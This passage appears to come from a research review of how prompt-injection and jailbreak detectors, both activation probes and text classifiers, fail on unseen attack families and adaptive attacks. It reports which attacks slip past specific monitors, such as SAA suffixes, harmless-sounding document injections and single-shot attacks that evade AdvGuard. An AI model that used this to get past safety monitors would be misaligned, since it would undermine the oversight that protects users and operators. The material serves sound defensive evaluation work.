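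Test results also look too good if the tester adjusts the detection threshold for each test set. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of three released prompt-injection detectors once, for a false positive rate of 1% on one collection, and kept them fixed while the attacks changed. The detectors read text, not activations. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. On average, they gave the missed attacks at least a 99% probability of being benign. Sending borderline cases to a second check would have caught few of these attacks, because few were borderline.

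### When an adaptive attack fails

One successful adaptive attack proves that a detector has a weakness, even if the attacker was weak. Biswas deliberately used a weak attacker with no access to the detectors' internals, and it still drove their miss rates close to 100%. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have been poor. The tester finds some attack a′ in A(B) and measures D(a′), which is at or above the true minimum of D over A(B).

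It can be hard to guess how far above the measured rate an attacker's success could be. Alotaibi and Ahmed put a separate guard model in front of the open model Vicuna-7B. One adaptive attack reached 74% of its goals without any defence and 3% with the guard. A tester who ran only that attack would have reported that the defence was almost impassable. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, had a 19% success rate against the guard. Fomin reports that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and concluded that static evaluations overstate robustness.

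The simplest way to check whether a failed attack is evidence that a detector works is to run the attack on the undefended model. If it rarely succeeds there, its failure against the detector can't show that the detector is doing anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model as their main target for this reason, and on the better-protected Llama-2 their attack succeeded too rarely for precise estimates. They also ran the attack on the undefended model more than once, and success on each of the 100 harmful requests was only partly consistent between two runs, with a correlation of 0.62. At a success rate of 74% per run, this implies that two runs together would get about 81% of the requests answered, so a request that fails in one run may succeed in the next.

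An adaptive attack should also do at least as well as a static one, because the attacker can always submit a published attack unchanged. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two static baselines alongside their adaptive attacks: the bare harmful request, and one fixed attack reused for every request. This comparison matters for a detector such as MTK on Llama-3, where copying one public attack family already lowers detection to 0.2%. If an adaptive test left detection at 10%, the search would have failed badly.

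An attack should succeed more often as its budget grows. Under one of Zaro's attacks, which could query the detector's score, detection by the 1D-CNN fell from 99.7% at the smallest budget to 99.3%, 90.9% and finally 18.7% at the largest, which allowed a typical feature to change about fivefold. If detection had not fallen, that would have suggested either a very robust detector or a search that was not working. Random changes of the same size left detection at 96.7% at the largest budget, so the search caused most of the drop. Zaro also tested whether the attack had stopped too early against the tree-based detectors by giving it more than twice as many passes, and detection barely changed.

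More knowledge of the model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Another of Zaro's attacks had full access to the 1D-CNN's internals and left detection at 97.0% at a budget of 0.2. The attack that could only query the score lowered detection to 90.9%, though on a smaller sample of connections. An attacker with full access can also query the score, so the 97.0% figure overstated detection against that attacker. An evaluation should therefore run several attacks and report the lowest detection rate.

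Finally, the altered attack must still work as an attack. Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered connections broke arithmetic rules that real traffic obeys, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Zaro repeated the experiment with the rules enforced and got much the same result. An altered prompt still works if the model does what the attacker wanted. To measure this, Biswas ran the missed injections on two live models and subtracted the rate at which the models behaved that way without an injection. Automated judges can be too lenient. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that one standard judge had counted as harmful, and only three met their stricter criterion of giving harmful help that someone could act on.

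In rare cases a tester can replace the search with a proof. For Zaro's tree-based detectors, an exact method established that at least 99.8% of the tested attack connections had no evading version within a budget of 0.2. A linear probe permits an even simpler calculation. If an attacker could move the activation by any distance up to ε, the lowest reachable score would be

s(x) − ε‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. But attackers change text, not activations, and there may be no prompt that produces the activation in question. The formula therefore gives a floor that may be far too pessimistic, while a search over prompts gives a figure that may be far too optimistic.

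### Claims and the tests they need

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The probe recognises new examples of attacks it trained on. | Random split, after removing duplicates |
| The probe doesn't depend on the style of one collection. | Leave-one-dataset-out, with related collections left out together |
| The probe catches unseen families on average. | Leave-one-family-out, with related families left out together, at a fixed FPR and over several training draws |
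| The probe misses at most 5% of unseen families. | Leave-one-family-out on at least 59 independently drawn families, with no misses |
| Training on known attacks mostly teaches the probe their signatures. | Random split and leave-one-family-out on the same probe, next to a probe trained on plain requests |
| An attacker can push detection below a stated level. | One successful adaptive attack that still works on the model |
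| No attacker with a stated budget can push detection below that level. | Several adaptive attacks that pass the checks on strength give support; only an exact search gives proof |
| Training on known attacks raises the attacker's cost. | Adaptive attacks on an attack-trained probe and on a probe trained on plain requests, at the same FPR, comparing cost per success |

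## What does a probe learn from known attacks?

A probe gives the most weight to whatever best separates its training classes, and a wrapper that appears only around attacks may separate them better than harmful intent does.

### A worked example with two features

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an activation has only two features, one for harmful content and one for the wrapper. The features vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Benign prompts centre on (0, 0) and attacks from one known family centre on (2, 3), so the wrapper separates the groups better than the content does.

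A mean-difference probe takes the difference between the two group averages as its weights, which gives

s = 2 × content + 3 × wrapper

With unlimited data, logistic regression would settle on the same direction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe performs as follows:

1. In each group, the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) = 3.606.
2. Benign scores average 0, so the threshold is 2.326 × 3.606 = 8.39.
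3. Known attacks average 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. The probe catches 90% of them.
4. A new family with the same harmful content but without the wrapper centres on (2, 0). Its scores average 4, which is 1.22 standard deviations below the threshold, and the probe catches 11%.

A probe that used content alone would catch 37% of the attacks in each family. Using the wrapper therefore raises detection by 53 percentage points on the known family and lowers it by 26 points on the new one. A test on a random split would show only the increase, since the probe's AUROC on the known family is 0.995.

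The wrapper also causes false alarms. Harmless prompts in the known wrapper centre on (0, 3), and the probe flags 57% of them. It is five times as likely to flag one of these harmless prompts as it is to flag a harmful prompt from the new family.

Now suppose the training set contains nine families of equal size, each with its own wrapper feature. Every attack has the same harmful content, but each wrapper appears in only a ninth of them. The average attack therefore has 2 units of content and 3/9 of a unit of each wrapper, and these averages become the weights.

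| Training data | Known attacks caught | New family caught | Harmless prompts flagged in a known wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | 90% | 11% | 57% |
| Three families | 63% | 21% | 12% |
| Nine families | 46% | 30% | 3% |
| Content feature only | 37% | 37% | 1% |

Training on more attack families shifts the probe's weight from the wrappers to the content. The probe then catches more attacks from new families but fewer from the families it trained on. Whether that is a loss overall depends on which attacks people use. If they use all nine families equally, the one-family probe catches 90% of attacks from one family and 11% from each of the others, or about 20% overall, while the nine-family probe catches 46%.

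But adding more families only dilutes features that differ between them. If all nine families had the same wrapper feature, perhaps because every attack is longer than the benign prompts, its average would stay at 3 and the probe would be no better than one trained on a single family.

### Position, length and formatting

Prompt-injection probes rely on shared features of this kind. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on six open models in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent does banking, office, Slack and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. In the usual training data, the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked conversations. This means the two groups also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

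To test how much those differences matter, they fitted a classifier to seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the length of the text. On applications that appeared in training, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to that of the probes, so a probe could do well on this test without detecting injections.

They then built comparisons that varied one thing at a time. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from clean conversations to the training data as negatives, and unformatted attacks as positives. The table shows the share of each type of text that the probes flagged in familiar applications at the default threshold, as a median over the six models. Its middle column separates the effect of the new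 data from the effect of a change in the fitting procedure.

| Text | Standard probe | New fitting procedure, standard data | New fitting procedure, added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The standard probe ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87, so it did detect something about the injection. But it also flagged almost every harmless notice in the attack's format. In the two-feature example, adding harmless prompts at (0, 3) to the benign class has the same effect as the look-alikes here. It moves the benign average towards the wrapper, which reduces the wrapper's weight.

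Each shortcut needed its own counterexamples. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut the share of look-alikes flagged to 12%, but false alarms on twins fell only to 37%. The look-alikes in training used just one of the six attack templates. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two of the others, the improved probe flagged 49% of them, while the original probe had flagged 92%. This is roughly what one would expect if each template has a partly separate wrapper feature.

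The default threshold makes the problem look worse than it would be in many deployments. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes and the improved probe flagged 2%. In unfamiliar applications, however, the better training data reduced the share of unformatted attacks flagged at the default threshold from 95% to 58%. The improved probe still ranked those attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78). Much of the drop therefore came from lower scores overall.

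In an earlier case study, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found similar problems in an agent that reads screenshots. They trained a probe to detect malicious banners on web pages, and it separated attacked pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish, keeping its size, position, font and colour. The confidence interval for the probe's AUROC on malicious against gibberish banners included 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The 0.998 is therefore poor evidence that the probe used the words, though a test on only 20 trajectories doesn't prove that it ignored them, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it did.

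### Collections of attacks have signatures too

A probe can also use the format, topics and style of a public collection as shortcuts. To measure how much this matters, Fomin assembled 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the injections are hidden in emails, code and tool outputs, and the benign prompts include ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company Enron.

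Two of the collections consist entirely of attempts to extract a password, and every example in both starts with the same system prompt. A probe can classify all of them correctly by recognising that system prompt, whatever the user then asks. Fomin merged the two for the leave-one-dataset-out test, leaving 17 collections.

All four models in the main comparison did much worse on left-out collections:

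| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, left-out collections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results on the random split don't predict which model will do worst, and they are a poor guide to performance on individual collections. When InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in tool outputs, was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of its injections on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

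The type of attack doesn't explain the differences either. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. Among benign datasets, it flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the Enron emails. These figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the errors can come both from poor separation between attacks and benign text and from shifts in the probe's scores across datasets.

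The gap remains on five collections that mix attacks and benign prompts, where accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when the tested collection was left out of training. So the gap isn't due only to the many collections that contain a single class, which make it unusually easy to infer the label from the source.

#### Measuring which features depend on one collection

To study what the probe had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a typical token. Each feature ideally corresponds to a single concept, so the weights of a probe trained on these features are easier to interpret.

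Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when collection i is left out. The coefficient retention of the feature is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A retention near 1 means that the feature's weight hardly changes whichever collection is left out. A retention near 0 means that the weight almost vanishes when one particular collection is left out, and a negative retention means that the weight changes sign. Fomin classed features with a retention of at most 0.5 as dataset shortcuts.

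By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were shortcuts on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were about equally active on malicious and benign prompts, so they mostly identified a source. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts and would have looked like good attack features in an ordinary check. One of these six had 3% retention because nearly all its weight depended on a single collection.

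Fomin tested whether these shortcuts cause the drop on left-out collections and doesn't claim that they do. Removing the 14 features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy on left-out collections by 0.7 points. Retention is also an imperfect measure of dependence. Logistic regression can move weight among correlated features after a small change in the data, so a weight may be unstable even if the probe's overall decision isn't.

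#### Why the signature is hard to remove

Removal is easy in the two-feature example because content and wrapper are independent, but in a real model they may overlap. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify each prompt's source from the raw activations that the attack probe reads, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best identified the source and retrained the attack probe.

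Removing the directions that identify a source lowered average accuracy on left-out collections by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some collections changed much more than the average. Detection improved by 21.4 points on a collection of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the directions that identify a source evidently also help to identify attacks, at least in some collections.

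Six other standard remedies worked better than this, but none raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. They included giving small collections more weight and training against a classifier that predicts the source. Using a small neural network as a more flexible probe didn't help either. On Llama, its AUROC on left-out collections was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe.

Although the probe depends on its training collections, it still catches many jailbreaks from unfamiliar ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks from left-out collections, while LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 28.9% of the same jailbreaks at a similar false-positive rate (3.7% against 3.0%). LlamaGuard, which was built for a different purpose, did far better on plain harmful requests, catching 97.4% against the probe's 64.7%.

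### Phrasing and trigger words

The shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found in probes trained on plain requests came from the wording of the requests themselves.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was between 84% and 100% accurate on held-out questions from the same collections, and usually above 95%. This suggested that the probes might not need the model's internal state, but it didn't show that they used the same cues as the classifier. A separate experiment tested that.

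GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of two collections without changing their meaning. The probes flagged only 0% to 17% of the rephrased versions, so the phrasing alone had triggered most of the false alarms.

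The probes were also sensitive to vocabulary. On XSTest, a set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, they flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions.

When prompted to classify requests directly, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of those in HarmBench as harmful. The probes, each trained on a single collection of harmful requests, caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench and in one case none. The probes' weights did not capture information that was available to the models.

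The very narrow training data may explain part of this failure. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes caught between 7.5% and 41.7% of AdvBench and HarmBench, depending on the training and test collections. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on many other collections but neither of these, caught 44.6% of the two combined. The studies differ in other ways, including how many benign prompts their probes flagged, so this is only weak evidence that more varied training data helps.

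#### NotInject

Text-based injection detectors have a similar bias. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure it. They ranked words by how much more often each appeared in injections than in ordinary prompts, then used a language model and three human reviewers to remove irrelevant ones. This left 113 trigger words, such as "ignore". A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences using these words, with equal numbers containing one, two and three.

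None of the four open-source injection detectors tested let through more than 60% of these sentences, when random guessing would let through about half. One detector flagged a user's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code.

To remedy this, they trained a detector, gave it every token in its vocabulary one at a time, and listed those it classed as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the listed tokens, similar to Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes, and trained again with these sentences added to the benign data. The resulting detector's average accuracy was above 83% across attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject.

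More recent general-purpose safety classifiers do better on the harmless sentences, though some remain sensitive to the number of trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, or four sentences out of 113. A low false-positive rate on NotInject doesn't show that a detector catches injections, since one that never flags anything would score perfectly. When Li and Liu tested an earlier version of LlamaGuard, it passed most of the harmless sentences but missed many attacks.

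Harmful content may also be the wrong feature for detecting prompt injection. In a controlled comparison, Biswas found that released text detectors responded mainly to harmful wording and much less to whether the text was an instruction hidden in a document. Such a detector can flag a harmless sentence because it sounds dangerous, and it can miss a politely worded injection. For prompt injection, the "content" feature in the two-feature example would have to represent a conflict with the user's request, which is harder to identify from the words alone.

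### When more variety doesn't help

The nine-family calculation also assumes that harmful content points in the same direction in every family. If it doesn't, averaging over more families weakens the signal from the content as well as the signal from the wrappers. David and Fomin tested how well a probe's direction transferred to a source left out of training. The AUROC was 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.74 on Gemma-4-12B, where the direction that separated malicious from benign prompts varied more between sources.

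On Gemma, adding an instruction to classify the input after each prompt and reading the activation at the end of that instruction raised the figure to 0.93 without changing the training examples. The probe ranked attacks about as well when the instruction used the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as when it used "malicious" and "benign", so the request to classify mattered more than the criterion. The gain was smaller in ordinary leave-one-dataset-out tests, at up to about four points of AUROC, and there was little gain on Qwen.

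Training a probe on more varied harmful examples can also raise its scores for all prompts without making it better at separating harmful prompts from safe ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared a probe trained on one source of harmful requests with one trained on a mixture. On XSTest, the single-source probe flagged 12% of safe prompts and the mixed-source probe flagged 64%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.78 to 0.79. The mixed-source probe also caught more unsafe prompts, but lowering the single-source probe's threshold would have had much the same effect.

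One possible explanation is that the added requests shared alarming vocabulary with the original ones, and the benign training prompts mostly lacked it. In the two-feature example, that vocabulary would be a wrapper common to every family, so adding families would not dilute it. Raising the threshold could bring the false positives back down to 12%, but the probe would also lose most of the extra detections.

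## Do probes catch attack families left out of training?

Every jailbreak family is new to a probe trained on plain requests, so that probe's detection rate on jailbreaks is the baseline. If a probe trained on attacks does no better than this on families left out of its training, the attack examples didn't help it detect new families.

### The baseline

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this baseline with their linear probe on four open chat models and twelve jailbreak families. They set the thresholds on about 1,000 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The fourth column below instead uses thresholds set on 200 curated instructions. The last column covers SAA, a family that adds a template and a suffix to each request.

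| Model | Mean AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at nominal 5% FPR, curated threshold | Caught at 5% FPR, real-user threshold | SAA caught at 5% FPR, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 46.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 0% |

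With the curated thresholds, the probe seems to catch most attacks left out of its training, but those thresholds also flagged 12% to 20% of real users' benign prompts. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points, and tightening the false-positive budget to 1% lowered it by about as much again.

At the 1% setting, the probe caught no SAA prompts on any of the four models, for two different reasons. On Llama-3, the AUROC for SAA was 0.586, which is little better than chance, so no threshold would have helped much. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.968, but the attacks scored just below the threshold, and loosening it to 5% caught almost half of them. New attack examples might fix the problem on Llama-3, while Mistral may need only a looser threshold, if the operator can tolerate the false alarms.

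Other detectors that read the model's internals had similar gaps. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK, GradSafe (which compares the parameter changes a prompt would cause with those caused by known safe and unsafe prompts) and HiddenDetect (which looks for signs of refusal in the activations). None had an average detection rate above the 41.6% that the linear probe reached on Llama-3 at the 1% setting. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% setting. These results don't rank the detectors fairly, because GradSafe and HiddenDetect had to be adapted for some of the models.

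How hard an attack family is to detect depends on the model. The SAA suffix defeated MTK on Llama-3 but not on Mistral. The reverse held for AutoDAN, another family, with 96% caught on Llama-3 and 11% on Mistral.

Windowed perplexity, a much simpler filter, covered part of the gap. It measures how improbable each stretch of a prompt is under a language model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, it caught every SAA prompt on three models and a quarter of them on Vicuna, although its average catch rate over the twelve families was only 9% to 17%. Running it beside the probe, with both set at 1%, would flag at most 2% of benign prompts. For SAA, adding this filter may be easier than collecting examples and retraining the probe.

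### Adding one family's examples

Tehabsim and colleagues did not add jailbreaks to the linear probe's training set, but they ran the closest equivalent on MTK, which makes it easy to see what the new examples change.

MTK stores 1,600 reference prompts, called anchors, half of them benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it sorts the anchors by their distance from the new prompt and finds the average rank of the k nearest benign ones:

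r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious anchors closer than the j-th nearest benign anchor. If k = 4 and no malicious anchor is closer than any of the four nearest benign anchors, those four rank first to fourth and r is 2.5. If 20 malicious anchors are closer than all four, r is 22.5. MTK then uses an anomaly detector to decide whether the series of r values across layers differs from that of benign prompts.

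On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious anchors ahead of their benign neighbours than benign prompts did, so the attacks looked more benign by this measure.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 600 malicious anchors that came from one public collection. In the control condition, the replacements were other ordinary malicious prompts from the same collection. In the main condition, they were prompts shaped like SAA attacks, built from material outside the test set. After each change, the researchers refitted the anomaly detector and reset its threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate. The table gives averages over three sets of anchors.

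| Model | SAA caught: original anchors | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-shaped anchors | Other eleven families: original anchors | Other eleven: control | Other eleven: SAA-shaped anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

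On Llama-3, MTK caught almost no SAA attacks before the new anchors were added and all of them afterward, but its detection rate on the other eleven families fell by about six points. If attackers used all twelve families equally, the average detection rate would rise from 72% to 75%. An attacker who was already choosing at random among the other eleven would get past MTK more often, once in 3.7 attempts instead of once in 4.7, but attackers would lose SAA, which had been the easiest way past it.

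The trade-off is much the same on Vicuna. On Llama-2, detection of the other families is no lower than in the control, so the drop seems to come from replacing any 200 anchors. On Mistral, MTK already caught many SAA prompts, but the new anchors lowered detection of SAA and almost eliminated detection of everything else. The reason is unclear, and a developer who had tested only on Llama-3 would not have expected this result.

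Two further anchor variants help show whether the detector responds to an attack's shape or its content. Tehabsim and colleagues call them "shuffle" and "random" without describing how they built them, but the names suggest that one scrambles the suffix and the other substitutes random text. Both raised detection of SAA to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, as the faithful copies did. On Llama-2, the shuffled version reached 67.0% and the random one 37.6%, compared with 70.6% for the faithful copies. If the names mean what they suggest, the anchors mostly had to resemble the attack's general form, not reproduce its exact text. Harmful content alone was not enough, because the control anchors were also malicious and did not improve detection of SAA.

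The signature claim predicts this, but a decisive test would measure how often the altered detector flags harmless requests with an SAA-style suffix, which Tehabsim and colleagues did not report. Resetting the threshold on ordinary traffic would not reveal any false positives of this kind, since few ordinary users write prompts with such suffixes.

Three badly formatted entries out of 1,600 in the malicious reference pool also affected the results. They often ranked close to SAA prompts on Llama-2. Across 50 random draws of anchors, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these entries in the draw (a rank correlation of 0.83), but the detection rate at the 5% setting remained low.

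A linear probe wouldn't necessarily have the same losses. MTK classifies inputs by their distance from a fixed number of anchors, so each new anchor replaces an old one, whereas a probe's training set can grow without dropping old examples. But a probe has only one set of weights and one threshold, so learning one family's wrapper can lower detection of another, as in the two-feature example.

### An attack-trained probe with a source removed

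*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) provides direct evidence on attack-trained probes, using attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. Kulkarni reasoned that the attacker has to steer the conversation from harmless talk to a harmful request, so the model's activation should move further than in an ordinary conversation, whatever the topic. The probe uses an XGBoost classifier to combine the activation at each user turn with five numbers that describe how far and how abruptly the activation has moved since earlier turns.

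The probe on Gemma 3 27B, when trained on generated conversations, caught 93.8% of attacks in new generated conversations and flagged 3.5% of the benign ones. On real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, probes trained only on generated conversations flagged 99.1% of the benign ones.

Kulkarni then trained on three sources: 1,125 generated conversations, 1,200 real ones from LMSYS and 300 from SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks. The best of four models caught 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false positives. The test conversations were new but came from the same three sources, so this is close to a random-split result. The probe caught none of the SafeDialBench attacks when the 300 SafeDialBench conversations were left out of training, and it flagged every benign conversation when the benign LMSYS conversations were left out.

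SafeDialBench has seven attack strategies that the other sources lack, but it also has its own style, so leaving it out of training removes both the techniques and the style. The probe may still have ranked the attacks above benign conversations, because the detection rate of zero was measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A developer who shipped the probe with that threshold would still have had no protection against these attacks.

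The result is discouraging because the activation's movement was supposed to be independent of any particular attack. Using only the five movement numbers, the classifier caught 87% to 93% of attacks but flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations, perhaps because ordinary users also change the subject. Adding the full activation made the classifier far more precise, but also gave it thousands of other numbers, some of which may identify the source.

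### A detector that transferred almost perfectly

AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, is the most favourable case, with an average detection rate of 99.98% on left-out families. This rate makes sense because AdvGuard does not measure the model's activations, and its later stages do not measure the wording of a prompt.

1. AdvGuard converts each query in a user's session into a vector that represents its meaning, and links the query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough.
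2. An attacker who keeps rewording one request builds up a large group of linked queries. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each group and uses a statistical test to pick out groups whose total is unusually high.
3. A small neural network classifies those groups from the pattern of links and their strengths.

The network in the last step doesn't receive the query's text, so it can't learn an attack's phrasing. A separate classifier checks the text of each query individually. In tests on conversational traffic, that classifier alone caught 69% of the attack queries, and the whole system caught all of them.

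The left-out families are also very similar to the others in the pattern this detector looks for. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* used four families, based on repeated paraphrasing, optimisation, an attacking agent and automated mutation of prompts. All four involve long runs of related attempts at the same goal, and AdvGuard looks for those runs. Leaving one family out of training changes the tool that writes the queries but not the pattern that the classifier measures, so the four may effectively be a single family for this detector. Detection was 99.9% for one left-out family and 100% for the other three.

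The zero false positives in that test are harder to carry over to real use. A separate test mixed the same four attacks with real conversations from WildChat, and AdvGuard caught 98% of the attack queries and flagged 3.4% of the benign ones. About a tenth of the queries were attacks, so roughly a quarter of the flags were false alarms. At the same detection rates, if one query in a thousand were an attack, about 97% of the flags would be false alarms.

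AdvGuard also needs a group of at least 30 related queries before it analyses the links. It is therefore suited to detecting an attacker who is still searching for an attack that works. Someone who arrives with a finished attack and uses it once doesn't produce such a group, so only the text classifier can stop them.

### How different is the new family?

These results suggest that detection falls as the left-out family becomes less like the ones in training. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested this with BERT, a small language model that they trained to classify the text of a prompt. They had about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts. On random splits, the classifier caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks. They then left out one type at a time:

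| Type left out | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Claims that the model is a superior version | 100% |
| Claims of administrator access | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% |
| Character role play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

The first three types belong to one broader group, so when one was left out, two similar types remained in training. The ethical appeal, a moral argument for breaking the rules, has no similar types, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a more distinct strategy is less likely to be detected.

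The order fits that conclusion, but the evidence is thin. It rests on one type, ethical appeals, with ten hand-labelled examples. A classifier with just over 80% accuracy labelled the rest of the data, so some ethical appeals may have stayed in training under another label, which would make the type look easier to catch than it is. Probes also caught simulated jailbreaking no better than role play, even though related types stayed in training.

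The high detection rates are probably due in part to vocabulary that all the attack types share. The attacks are mostly prompts that people wrote for chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many discuss OpenAI, its policies or the model's ethics. Classifiers that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of up to 0.987 on the random splits. A new attack type from the same community may therefore use a new strategy but still share much of its wording with the known attacks.

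It is also hard to measure in advance how distinct new attacks are. Biswas trained a classifier to tell one set of standalone prompt injections from three other sets of attacks, intending to use its accuracy as a distance. It separated all three almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, even though one was a set of jailbreaks that released detectors handle well, so this simple measure couldn't predict which attacks the detectors would miss. The result doesn't contradict Hawkins and colleagues, because their claim concerns distance from the training data, and Biswas measured distance from the data used to set the thresholds.

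### Released detectors meet new attacks

Biswas tested three text detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. They are a useful comparison for probes because their developers trained them on known attacks. The table shows how each performed with its threshold fixed on benign standalone prompts.

| Attacks missed | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M parameters | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M parameters |
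|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Standalone injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful instruction inside a document | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Harmless-sounding instruction inside a document | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The detectors do well on jailbreaks, which Biswas considers close to what they were built to catch. They do worst on injections in which the hidden instruction contains nothing harmful and merely overrides the task, for example by making the model answer in another language.

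Even with thresholds reset to give a 1% false-positive rate on benign documents, the three detectors missed 96% to 100% of the harmless-sounding instructions. ProtectAI-v2 tended to score injected documents below clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.42.

A general language model that Biswas prompted to act as a judge separated the same attacks from benign documents well (AUROC 0.91). It still missed 80.5% of the attacks because its threshold had been set on standalone prompts and was far too strict for documents. It flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, so a threshold set on documents would have caught more attacks while keeping false positives within the 1% limit.

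The detectors' confidence in their misses is partly a result of the low thresholds. These lie between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack must have received at least a 97% probability of being benign. But Biswas found that the missed attacks did not cluster just under the threshold. Their average attack probability was about 0.001 to 0.007, between a thirtieth and half of the threshold.

A standard calibration check can miss this because it compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies over all test inputs. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful instructions in documents, the calibration error was only 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so the benign documents dominated the average.

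About 41% of the document injections worked on one live model and 43% on another, and there was no sign that the detectors were better at catching these than the ones that failed. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 53% to 68% of the working attacks.

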